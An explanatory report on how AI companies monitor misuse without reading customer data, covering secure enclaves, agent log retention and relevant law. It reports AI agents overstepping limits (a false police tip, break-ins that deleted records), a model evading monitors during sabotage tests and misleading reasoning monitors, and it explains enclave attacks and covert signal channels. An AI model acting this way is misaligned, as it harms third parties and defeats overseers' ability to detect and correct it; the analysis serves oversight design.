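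In its announcement, Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts" but does not make clear whether this includes accounts at different companies. With Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and keeps all the data in its environment. Amazon could in principle compare its own customers, but nobody could easily connect an attack on an Amazon customer with an attack on a Google customer.

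EFS did not create this blind spot, because Amazon does not share retained Bedrock conversations with Anthropic even under the standard rule. The companies could exchange warning signs without the conversations themselves, such as the internet addresses that known attackers use, but a list of addresses helps only after somebody has recognised the first attack.

### How Anthropic would learn that its detector is wrong

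Detectors for rare events produce mostly false alarms, even when they are quite accurate. Suppose 20 of a million sessions are attacks, and a detector flags 90% of the attacks and 0.1% of everything else. It will flag 18 attacks and about 1,000 innocent sessions, so fewer than 2% of its alerts will be correct.

Under the standard rule, Anthropic's reviewers can read flagged conversations to check whether an alert was right. Under EFS, only the customer knows, and the data may not be used to train classifiers. A customer could tell Anthropic whether each alert was right in one word, without revealing the conversation. But security teams have little reason to do this for a thousand false alarms, and the companies that did reply might not be typical.

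The two missed attacks are harder to learn about because they produce no alerts. Anthropic could plant invented attacks in a willing customer's account and count how many the software flags, but that would only measure how well it detects the kinds of attack Anthropic can imagine. To find other kinds, somebody has to look through ordinary conversations that no detector has flagged.

### Clio and the study of conversations in groups

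Anthropic built a tool called Clio to do this with little human reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into groups.
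3. Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, and Claude checks the descriptions for anything that could identify a person.
4. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse.

The team tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can describe what most people are doing. It is weaker evidence that Clio can detect rare attacks, because if a million sessions contained 20 attacks, a tool could miss all of them and still describe the overall mix almost perfectly.

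Clio has found misuse that checks on single requests would have missed. In 2024 it revealed a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for manipulating search engines, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. The network was large enough to form its own group, whereas the invoice thief's ten requests would probably go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary questions about suppliers and payments.

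The tool's privacy protections add to this problem. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes minimum group sizes and a focus on broad patterns, never on an individual customer's behaviour. Those limits suit research into how people use AI, but an investigator looking for a thief needs to know which account to examine.

Some later work has aimed at better monitoring, and some at stronger privacy. In 2025 Anthropic described a method for monitoring AI agents that operate a computer, which summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. This can help a reviewer spot, for example, an operation that generates fake clicks on adverts, where each click looks harmless. The same year, Liu, Cohen and colleagues published *Urania*, a system similar to Clio that adds differential privacy, which makes it harder for a single unusual conversation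 to show up at all.

All of these methods need stored conversations, so none can be used to study past use by a customer with ZDR. With EFS the conversations exist, and a tool like Clio could in principle run inside the customer's storage and send Anthropic only descriptions of large groups of conversations. It is unclear whether Anthropic plans this or customers would allow it.

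## OpenAI's monitoring of data its staff cannot read

Like Anthropic, OpenAI had the problem that checking one request at a time misses misuse spread over many. Its response, Private Safety Processing, also uses software to read stored conversations so that employees don't have to. Anthropic's alerts go to the customer, but OpenAI itself receives a short signal about each suspected case, so a company that misuses the model can't suppress the alert. However, OpenAI may have to act on the signal without knowing what anyone wrote.

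### What OpenAI learns and what it does not

OpenAI previewed the system on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Under Zero Data Retention (ZDR), prompts and responses stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores them itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.

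In both versions, automated software reads related conversations together. It looks for people who repeatedly probe the model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise an attack as routine research. It also looks for AI agents that exceed their authority, for example by carrying on after the user tells them to stop. *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes the software as an AI agent that analyses inputs and outputs across several sessions once something triggers it. If the analysis needs a trigger, a thief whose requests all look ordinary might never set it off.

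When the software finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets a *safety signal* with a category and a severity, and uses it to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI did not list the categories in its announcement or explain what action it might take.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. He adds that OpenAI's approach moves the burden of investigating to the customer. He was describing Anthropic's policy before the company announced a replacement for it.

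The system is only for eligible business and API customers, who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that nothing changes for people with personal ChatGPT plans, which never offered zero data retention.

### Six ways to handle the same request

By November, OpenAI's API documentation listed six arrangements. The table shows what each one keeps for safety monitoring.

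| Arrangement | What is stored | Where | May OpenAI's staff read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Prompts, responses and classifier results, usually for up to 30 days | OpenAI | Yes |
| Modified abuse monitoring | No prompts or responses | Nowhere | There is nothing to read |
| Zero data retention | No prompts or responses | Nowhere | There is nothing to read |
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Prompts and responses | Storage the customer controls | Only what the customer shares |
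| Private retention with Private Safety Processing | Prompts and responses, possibly only some of them | OpenAI, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety retention | Prompts and responses that classifiers flag | Presumably OpenAI | Yes |

Suspected child sexual abuse images are an exception. OpenAI scans images when customers submit them, and if a classifier flags one, OpenAI keeps it for a person to examine, even under ZDR or private retention. US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material.

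Modified abuse monitoring and ZDR look identical in the table because they differ only in what the API saves for the customer's convenience. Under modified monitoring, customers can ask OpenAI to save a response for later retrieval. Under ZDR, the main text interfaces ignore such a request. Even under ZDR, OpenAI may keep encrypted working data derived from prompts on its processors for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated prompts. Some features, such as file storage, also save data whichever option the customer has chosen.

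OpenAI reserves the right to move a customer from ZDR or modified monitoring to private retention or safety retention for particular models. It may impose safety retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. In August, OpenAI had promised that its staff would not see content "even when it is flagged", but safety retention allows them to read flagged content. OpenAI must give the customer written notice in advance. This is fair to honest companies, but it also gives dishonest ones a chance to stop before staff start reading.

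Private retention may leave gaps in the evidence. The general description refers to "customer content", but according to a note covering two of OpenAI's interfaces, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. The note does not give the sample's size. If OpenAI kept a random tenth of the unflagged requests, the software would on average have only one of the invoice thief's ten to analyze, too few to reveal the fraud. Sampling whole accounts rather than individual requests would avoid this problem for the accounts kept.

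It is also unclear who holds the keys under private retention. In August, OpenAI announced that the customer would hold them. The documentation mentions encryption but not who can decrypt the logs, and it allows human review where the law requires it. If only the customer could decrypt the logs, OpenAI could not review them even when the law required it. The exception may refer only to abuse images, which OpenAI handles separately, but customers still cannot assume that they hold the keys. OpenAI does let customers manage their own keys for data saved by its API features, but its description of that service does not include monitoring logs. The documentation refers customers to a technical white paper for more detail on private retention.

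### How a secure enclave could keep the reviewer honest

Encryption protects stored conversations only until somebody needs to read them. LinkedIn could add up encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but an AI model that looks for signs of a cyberattack needs readable text. At some point a computer must hold both the key and the decrypted text, and whoever runs that computer could copy them.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is meant to prevent this. It works in three steps.

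1. *Isolated memory.* The processor sets aside an area for one program. It encrypts the program's data before writing them to memory and decrypts them only to compute with them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that this protects the data even if an intruder has taken over the operating system. In the version described in Google's *Don't Trust, Verify*, neither the cloud company nor the customer who set up the project can look inside.
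2. *Remote attestation.* The processor calculates a *hash* of the program, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the code. It then signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware.
3. *Key release.* The enclave sends the signed fingerprint to the service that guards the decryption keys. That service releases a key only if the fingerprint matches a program the customer has approved. The guard can belong to a different company. Google Cloud gives the example of a program in a Google enclave that uses its attestation to reach keys or data held at Amazon.

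*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) writes the second step as:

attestation = signature, made with the hardware's secret key, on (hash of the code, nonce)

The *nonce* is a random number that the checker generates for each request. Without it, an attacker could run the approved program once, save the signed result and present it later while running something else.

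With these steps in place, OpenAI's reviewing software could read a bank's conversations on a machine that OpenAI owns, and the bank would not have to rely on a promise that no employee was looking. OpenAI does not mention enclaves in its announcement or in its description of the retention modes. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a summary of a conference talk, Tetali argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support safety checks without routine human access. Tetali leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, so the company is clearly interested in the technique, but the summary does not connect it to Private Safety Processing.

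### What attestation does not prove

A matching fingerprint proves which program the enclave is running, but not that the program is safe. If the approved code included an instruction to send flagged conversations to OpenAI, the enclave would send them, so someone the customer trusts has to read the code first.

That reader would have to review the program often. Any change to it changes its fingerprint, so the customer must approve each update or let someone else do so. A provider that learns of a new attack wants to update its detector the same day, without publishing it for attackers to study. An independent auditor could inspect each version in private, but this would take time. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved challenges, along with appeals and incidents.

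The signal itself could also leak information. If OpenAI used 20 categories and five levels of severity, there would be 100 possible signals, and each signal could carry at most log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. That is less than the eight bits computers normally use to store one letter. But a program written to leak data could encode a message across many signals, and 1,000 of them could carry about 830 letters. Limiting the number of signals would help, as would letting the customer see every signal OpenAI receives.

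Enclaves also have weaknesses. A program may pass a check and change afterwards. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which proposes using enclaves for the servers that relay requests to AI models, cites research on this problem. Attackers can also use *side channels*, indirect traces such as the power a chip consumes. *PAL\*M* (2026), a paper on attestation for large AI models, cites studies of such attacks on Intel's enclaves.

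In 2025, academic researchers also published several physical attacks, including WireTap and TEE.fail, in which someone with access to the server fits an inexpensive device between the processor and its memory. The chips encrypted the same data at the same memory address identically each time, so the attacker could recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. Some attacks recovered the keys that sign attestations, which would let a fake enclave pass the check.

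These attacks involve attaching hardware to a server. A remote hacker or a curious engineer cannot easily do that in a guarded data centre, but the company that runs the data centre can. An enclave would therefore protect a bank's conversations well against most of OpenAI's employees, but less well against OpenAI or its cloud provider if either decided to break in.

### A false alarm at a hospital

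Suppose a hospital group uses an OpenAI model under ZDR with Private Safety Processing. Its security team wants to know whether an intruder could tamper with the pumps that give patients their drugs. Over two weeks, the team asks the model to look for flaws in the pump software, write code that demonstrates each flaw, and work out whether someone could reach the pumps from the guest Wi-Fi. Together, the requests look like preparation for an attack on a hospital.

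The hospital receives the full alert, has the conversations and knows who wrote them, so it can resolve the alert by calling them. OpenAI receives something like "cyberattack, high severity", presumably linked to the hospital's account. It must decide whether to restrict the account, and it has not said whether it would wait for the hospital's explanation first. A restriction could interrupt other work that depends on the model.

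To appeal, the hospital can choose to share relevant information. It could explain that the work was a security test, but a criminal could say the same. A contract with the testers would be more convincing. The conversations would be the strongest evidence, but they describe unrepaired flaws in equipment that keeps people alive, and the hospital chose ZDR to keep such information private.

An investigator who could read the log might clear the hospital without contacting it, for example if the testers had mentioned the serial numbers of their own spare pumps or asked how to fix each flaw. The investigator might also notice that an account with an innocent explanation had started copying patient records.

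To illustrate how useful this is, suppose that OpenAI receives 1,000 signals with the same category and severity, that 50 of them come from real attacks, and that an investigator who reads the conversations judges nine in ten correctly.

| OpenAI's policy | Attackers restricted | Innocent customers restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict everyone | 50 | 950 |
| Restrict no one | 0 | 0 |
| Restrict those the investigator judges guilty | 45 | 95 |

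Without the content, OpenAI cannot tell apart the cases within a category. It can ask for explanations, look at the customer's reputation or wait for a second signal. These may help, but a well-known hospital's excellent reputation would not reveal that someone was using its account with a stolen password.

Another problem is that the customer decides which conversations to share and could edit or leave out the worst ones. OpenAI could detect this without keeping any readable text. It could store a numbered fingerprint of each conversation, calculated from the text and a random number that only the customer keeps, so that nobody could guess the text from the fingerprint. If the customer later shared the conversation and its random number, OpenAI could recalculate the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed the text. A gap in the numbering of the shared conversations would reveal an omission.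 This is a standard technique, but OpenAI's announcement did not describe anything like it.

OpenAI handles suspected child abuse images differently, by having a person look at them. If a classifier flags a medical photograph of a child uploaded by a hospital, the reviewer may well recognise it as medical and clear the hospital, which loses some privacy but doesn't have to prove anything.

### Harms that nobody built a detector for

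False alarms at least tell OpenAI that there is something to discuss. A new kind of harm may produce no signal at all.

Suppose the hospital group also uses the model to shorten the letters patients take home, and the model sometimes omits a drug allergy when the original letter is very long. A reviewer built to look for cyberattacks and disobedient agents would have no reason to report this, because nobody is misusing the model and each shortened letter reads well.

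If a patient complained and OpenAI had ordinary logs, an investigator could read the letter, suspect its length was the cause and check other long letters from many hospitals. Under Private Safety Processing, the hospital has to discover the problem. It can read its own logs, but one missing allergy looks like a one-off mistake. If 50 hospitals each had one such case, each might correct its own letter without telling OpenAI.

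A general-purpose AI reviewer might do better than a fixed list of detectors because it could flag problems that fit no predefined category. But OpenAI would then receive a signal such as "other, medium severity" and would have to ask the customer what "other" meant.

Once someone identifies the harm, OpenAI could write a new detector for missing allergies and run it on the letters still in customers' storage. That would be impossible under ordinary ZDR, so Private Safety Processing is an improvement here. The search could only cover conversations that customers had kept, and OpenAI set no minimum retention period in its announcement. Customers might also refuse to let new software search their data for purposes they had not agreed to.

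Access to content would not guarantee that OpenAI found such harms. If the model left out an allergy in one of every 100,000 conversations, a person who read 1,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a case. Reading is most useful when an investigator already has a clue, such as a complaint. OpenAI can still follow up clues in the conversations of customers with default logs. But if hospitals and banks mostly choose stricter terms, OpenAI will learn least about the uses where mistakes could do the most damage.

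Automated reviewers may also miss harms they were built to detect. In its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that it monitors all outside use of the model with tools for signs that the model is acting against its user's wishes. In tests that pushed the model to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes did so when asked to carry out sabotage. OpenAI also found that the model behaved better overall than its predecessor, so the test results are more a reason to doubt the monitors than a sign that sabotage is common. If an engineer learned of a missed case, they could use readable logs to study how the model had avoided detection, but under Private Safety Processing they would need the customer's help.

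### Which claims a customer can check

Some of OpenAI's promises are easy to verify, and others depend largely on trust.

| Promise | Can a customer check it? |
|---|---|
| Conversations stay in storage the customer controls | Yes, for the stored copy |
| OpenAI keeps no other copy | No |
| OpenAI's staff cannot decrypt stored conversations | Partly, if the customer holds the keys and its key service records every use |
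| OpenAI's staff see only a category and a severity | No, unless attestation or an outside audit confirms it |
| The software detects misuse across conversations | No, unless OpenAI publishes test results or permits tests |

The second promise is the hardest to check. OpenAI's servers must read a prompt to answer it, whatever happens to the stored copy afterwards. A customer can inspect its own storage but cannot tell from this whether another copy exists elsewhere. The key records show when the reviewing software requested a key, but not what it did with the text.

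The last promise matters most for safety, and a customer could test it with invented attacks if OpenAI gave permission. If the software missed all 20 of 20 attacks, the customer would have good reason to think it rarely catches attacks of that kind. OpenAI published no detection or false alarm rates with its preview, so customers cannot tell how often they should expect to defend themselves.

Other companies have allowed more outside scrutiny of similar systems. Meta publishes a security guide to the enclaves that process WhatsApp messages for its AI features, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), which covers how a user's device verifies an attestation. Google hired the security firm NCC Group (2025) to examine Private AI Compute, its system for handling personal data in the cloud. Ten consultants spent 100 working days reviewing the overall design, the encrypted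 connections and the safety software. They did not review the underlying platform, which is built on AMD's enclave technology, so customers still had to rely on AMD for the isolation that the rest of the system depended on.

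## How long to keep the logs of AI agents

On 18 July 2026, one of Anthropic's AI models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Nobody noticed for 72 days. Anthropic could explain the tip only because it still had the agent's log, a record of the agent's instructions, its tool use and the results. Investigators can learn more from an agent log than from a chat log, but an agent log also exposes more people's private data, so it is harder to decide how long to keep it.

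### What the agent was doing

The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was taking part in an automated test. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its task as "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Its instructions prohibited it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit it from submitting forms. One of the random pages had a form for tips about a homicide.

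The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page did not describe the killer. The model included a request for the police to contact it but left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police on 7 October (8 October by its own account) and made the case public on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the case alongside other unintended actions, such as exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact".

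The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. The delay was 81 days, counting to 7 October. Detection took 72 of those days and reporting took nine, so Anthropic could have saved far more time by finding the tip sooner than by reporting it faster.

### If Anthropic had deleted the log after 30 days

Under a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have deleted the log on 17 August, six weeks before it found the tip. The police would probably never have learned that an AI sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It looked like a vague message from an anonymous witness, and nobody had a reason to trace it.

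Without the log, Anthropic would have struggled to explain the tip, even if somebody had traced it to the company. Anthropic might still have had the test's standard instructions, but not a record of what this agent had read or which other forms it had submitted. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but it would have had little basis for saying so, and the police would have had to take its word.

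These logs came from Anthropic's own test, so keeping them did not expose a customer's business. If a customer with a zero data retention contract had run the same agent, Anthropic would have had no log to search, and any evidence would have had to come from the customer's own records.

### How many incidents outlast their logs

A simple model shows how the retention period affects an investigation. If an undiscovered incident has the same chance of coming to light every day, the time to discovery follows an exponential distribution, and:

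share of incidents discovered while the log still exists = 1 − e^(−r ÷ m)

Here r is the number of days the company keeps the log, and m is the average number of days to discovery.

| Log kept for | Average discovery time of 60 days | Average discovery time of 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 22% |
| 90 days | 78% | 53% |
| 180 days | 95% | 78% |
| 365 days | 99.8% | 95% |

A company that keeps its logs for six months instead of one has about six times as much data for a hacker to steal. If harm takes 60 days on average to discover, the longer period raises the share of cases in which the logs still exist at discovery from 39% to 95%. Extending the period to a year adds less than five points. If discovery takes 120 days on average, extending it from six months to a year adds 17 points and is much easier to justify.

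Little evidence exists on the average delay before an incident is detected. Apart from the police tip, the best-documented delays come from cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. According to a letter to Anthropic from members of Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, one incident occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic later found another incident, from January, and did not identify the transcripts containing it until August.

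All three delays exceed 60 days, but the average delay across all incidents may not. Anthropic found these three incidents by searching old records. An incident that an engineer notices and fixes the same afternoon would not appear in such a search, and might never appear in a public report.

### What the calculation leaves out

The chance of discovering an incident varies from day to day. According to the congressional letter, Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Such a review can uncover several incidents of different ages at once.

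How long logs should be kept can also differ greatly between two sets of incidents with the same average discovery time. If monitoring software finds half of all incidents in an average of five days, and the rest take an average of 115, the overall average is still 60. A 30-day log would then exist for 61% of discoveries, and a 180-day log for 90%. The 30-day log covers more discoveries than before, but nearly all the incidents it misses are ones the software failed to catch, and investigators probably most need to understand those.

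Some of those incidents may be hard to find because the agent hid what it was doing. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and acted deceptively. The catalogue is not a random sample, so it does not show how often agents conceal things. But because some do, the short time it takes to discover other incidents is a poor guide to how long the worst ones will take to find.

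Deleting logs also distorts a company's estimate of how long it takes to discover incidents. Suppose the true average is 60 days, but the company can find incidents only in its logs, which it keeps for 30 days. It will find only the incidents that surface within 30 days, and those will take an average of about 14 days to discover. Its managers could then conclude in good faith that 30 days is more than enough.

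A log that still exists when an incident is discovered may be deleted during the investigation. Anthropic took nine days to review the police tip and report it. If an investigation takes nine days and logs are kept for 30, the incident has to be discovered within 21 days, and the share falls from 39% to 30%.

Faster detection would reduce the need for long retention. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access, blocks the action and alerts a person. But the agent that sent the tip was meant to have internet access, so this classifier might not have flagged it. Anthropic has since built tools that, in its tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations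 until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably.

### What an agent log contains

A chat log contains what a person typed and what the model answered. An agent log also contains whatever the agent opened along the way. If a manager asks an agent to find an unpaid invoice, it may search a mailbox, open 40 messages and read a colleague's request for sick leave before it finds the right one. A full log would include all of this:

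- the manager's request and the standing instructions from the company that built the agent
- each command, with its time and the files or web addresses involved
- the text, images and database records that came back
- any passwords or access tokens the agent used
- the model's written reasoning between steps

Unlike the manager, the colleague did not choose to use the agent and may never learn that the log exists. The same is true of customers in a database or strangers in a photograph. Deleting the manager's account would not necessarily delete these people's information, because the log might list it only under the manager's name.

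Credentials make a stolen log more dangerous. Bot Mutiny describes a case in which Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the server. Anyone who stole an unedited log of that session could try the same tokens. A company should therefore remove passwords and tokens, which investigators rarely need, before it stores a log, and keep only a label that shows which one the agent used.

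The cybersecurity incidents exposed the data of even more outsiders. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The log is the best evidence of whose data it took, but a complete log may contain a second copy of the stolen data. A list of the affected files and accounts would let the company warn the victims without storing everything the agent downloaded.

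### The laws that require logs and the laws that limit them

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest duty to keep logs, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other features, the article lists items to record, such as the start and end of each use. It has no list for an agent that screens job applicants, so the provider must decide which of the agent's steps are relevant events to record.

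Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. After the Digital Omnibus, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

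An agent that fills in forms on random web pages isn't in a high-risk category, so these articles would not have required anyone to keep the log of the police tip. They also wouldn't cover most office agents that read email or write code.

Under the GDPR, a company may keep personal data in an AI agent's logs only for as long as it needs the data. People can also demand that the company erase their data, for example when it no longer needs the data. The company can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

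For a high-risk system, the six-month minimum gives a company a good reason to refuse an early request for erasure. That reason is strongest for the events that Article 12 requires the company to record, and much weaker for the full text of a colleague's sick-leave email that the agent happened to open. After six months, or for an agent that isn't high-risk, the company has to justify keeping even the basic record. Evidence of how long it took to find past incidents would help, but a company that has always deleted its logs after 30 days won't have good evidence.

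California and New York require large AI developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The false tip was probably not serious enough to require a report under either law. If it had been, Anthropic's nine days would have met California's 15-day deadline but missed New York's.

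Neither deadline would have shortened the 72 days before Anthropic found the tip, because a company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. This gives companies an incentive to delete logs quickly, since they may then discover fewer incidents and have fewer to report. A reporting law would be harder to avoid this way if it also set a minimum period for keeping agent logs.

### What a court did with OpenAI's chats

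Any log a company keeps may last longer than planned. In May 2025, during a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to read their articles would erase the evidence.

OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The court order stopped this for people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts and for many business customers who connected their own software to its models. People with no part in the lawsuit therefore could not get OpenAI to erase a chat about an illness or a divorce. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and restricted access to a small legal and security team.

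OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, but it still had to keep the data it had already saved under the order. In November the judge told OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

A similar order for agent logs would affect many people who had never used the agent. It would also reach further back at companies that keep logs longer: a company with a 180-day limit would have six months of past records to freeze on the day of the order, compared with one month under a 30-day limit. Promising to delete logs on day 180 does not remove this drawback of long retention.

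### Keeping actions longer than content

A company can reduce that problem by keeping a short record of actions for a long time and deleting the content earlier. For the police tip, the short record might contain the time, the model, the web address and the fact that the agent submitted a form. On day 72, Anthropic could still have searched for forms sent to police websites and found this one. The police had the text, which together with the record could have established what the agent sent, but not the agent's reasoning when it wrote the tip or exactly what it had read.

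Actions and content cannot always be separated in the logs. A web address can contain a person's name, a command can contain a password, and text typed into a form is both an action and content. Someone has to decide how to treat each type of entry before the first deletion.

When Anthropic searched for further break-ins, it first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. A short record of actions could have supported that step. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, found the four known incidents again and found no others as severe. Without the transcripts' content, Anthropic would have had no practical way to tell which of the flagged ones mattered.

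The content of the transcripts also led Anthropic to change its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later restarted the models from points in the stored transcripts and edited the evidence they saw, which it could not have done with only a list of commands. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when given clearer evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic concluded that both models had behaved recklessly, and that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a way that justified carrying on.

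The model's reasoning can also mislead an investigator. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the reasoning, and the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had persuaded them that the environment was simulated. A reviewer who reads the actions before the model's explanation may be harder to fool.

### Showing that nobody has changed the record

An agent with access to the computer that stores its log might be able to edit the log, and so might an employee who wants to hide a mistake. Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in the four break-ins, but a company cannot count on this.

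A tamper-evident log links each entry to the one before it:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, new entry)

In a toy version, each fingerprint is three times the previous one plus the new entry. If the starting fingerprint is 0 and the entries are 12, 7 and 30, the fingerprints are 12, 43 and 159. If someone later changes the 7 to an 8, the last fingerprint becomes 162. They could hide the change here by lowering the third entry to 27, but with a real hash it is practically impossible to find an entry that restores the original fingerprint.

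The forger could still recalculate every fingerprint after the change, so the company regularly sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside, who can later compare it with the log. An investigator can then tell whether anyone altered or removed entries that the fingerprint covers. The method can't show whether an entry was true when the software wrote it, or whether the agent did something that the software never recorded.

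Deleting one person's data would normally break the chain. The company can avoid this by linking fingerprints of the entries instead of the entries themselves, so that it can delete an email and keep its fingerprint. If the fingerprint includes a random number to prevent people from guessing the email's contents, the company should destroy that number too, but an investigator could then no longer check another copy of the email against the fingerprint.

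### Encrypting the log and destroying the key

Copies of a log tend to spread to backups and other systems, where a company may forget to delete them. If the company encrypts each day's log with a different key, it can destroy that key to make every encrypted copy of the log unreadable. Separate keys for each customer or session would also let it honour an erasure request without losing everyone else's records.

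An investigator can use an encrypted log to answer the same questions as an ordinary log until the company destroys the key. After that, no one can read the content again, so destroying the key hastily can damage an investigation as much as deleting the log.

Encryption also allows an intermediate stage. For the first 30 days, approved staff and automated monitors could read the log. From then until day 180, nobody could open it without a second key held by another organisation, which would ask for a specific reason. This would protect people from casual searches of old records but make unexpected incidents harder to find. Nobody had complained about the police tip, so Anthropic would have had no reason to request that session's key unless a short record of actions pointed to it. Software in a secure enclave could search the sealed logs without showing them to staff, if the company and the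 second organisation agreed on what the software could look for.

### Giving the log to an outsider

An outside body could store a full copy of the log. This would help most when the company is under suspicion, because an investigator could find out what the agent did without relying on the company for an accurate and complete record. The investigator might still need the company's engineers to explain how its systems worked.

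Anthropic instead agreed to let an outside organization, METR, investigate the cybersecurity incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its first search had missed, and those transcripts contained the January incident.

This kind of access works only if the company still has the logs. Storing a permanent copy with an outsider would solve that problem, but hackers could steal the copy and courts could demand it. For agents that handle medical or legal files, it may be better for the outsider to hold only cryptographic fingerprints of the logs and one of the two keys needed to open them. The outsider could then check that the logs were intact and prevent the company from opening them alone, but would have nothing readable to leak. It could not recover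 logs that the company had deleted.

### Stopping deletion when somebody suspects an incident

A hold on deletion protects only the records that still exist when suspicion arises. It would not have saved a log of the police tip kept for 30 days, because nobody suspected anything until day 72. If the log had been kept for 90 days, Anthropic would have found the tip with 18 days left, and a hold would have preserved it if the investigation took longer than that.

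The hold should cover the session that prompted it, other runs of the same task, and other sessions with the same model and tools, so that an investigator can check whether the agent did the same thing elsewhere. But a hold on every log would repeat the problem with OpenAI's chats. A company could limit the hold by naming the records it needs, restricting who can read them, and letting the hold expire each month unless someone outside the investigating team renews it.

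News from another company can be a good reason for a temporary hold on deleting logs. If Anthropic had kept logs for 180 days and stopped deleting its test logs when it began its review on 23 July, it would have preserved records going back to 24 January. Without a hold, a search in August would have found records only from February onward, and those of the January incident would have been deleted. Because these were internal test logs, a broad hold would have affected far fewer outsiders than a hold on the logs of customers' agents.

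### Combining the methods

Under one reasonable schedule for customers' agents, the company would keep a short record of actions for two years. The content would be readable for 30 days and then sealed until day 180, when the company would destroy the key unless a hold applied. An outside body would keep the second key and fingerprints of both records. The table applies this schedule to Anthropic's three late discoveries.

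| | Full log kept for 30 days | Full log kept for 180 days | Combined schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip, found after 72 days | Nothing left | Everything | Actions, and content once the outside body agrees |
| April break-in, found after about three months | Nothing left | Everything | Actions, and content once the outside body agrees |
| January break-in, found in August | Nothing left | Nothing left without an earlier hold | Actions only, without an earlier hold |

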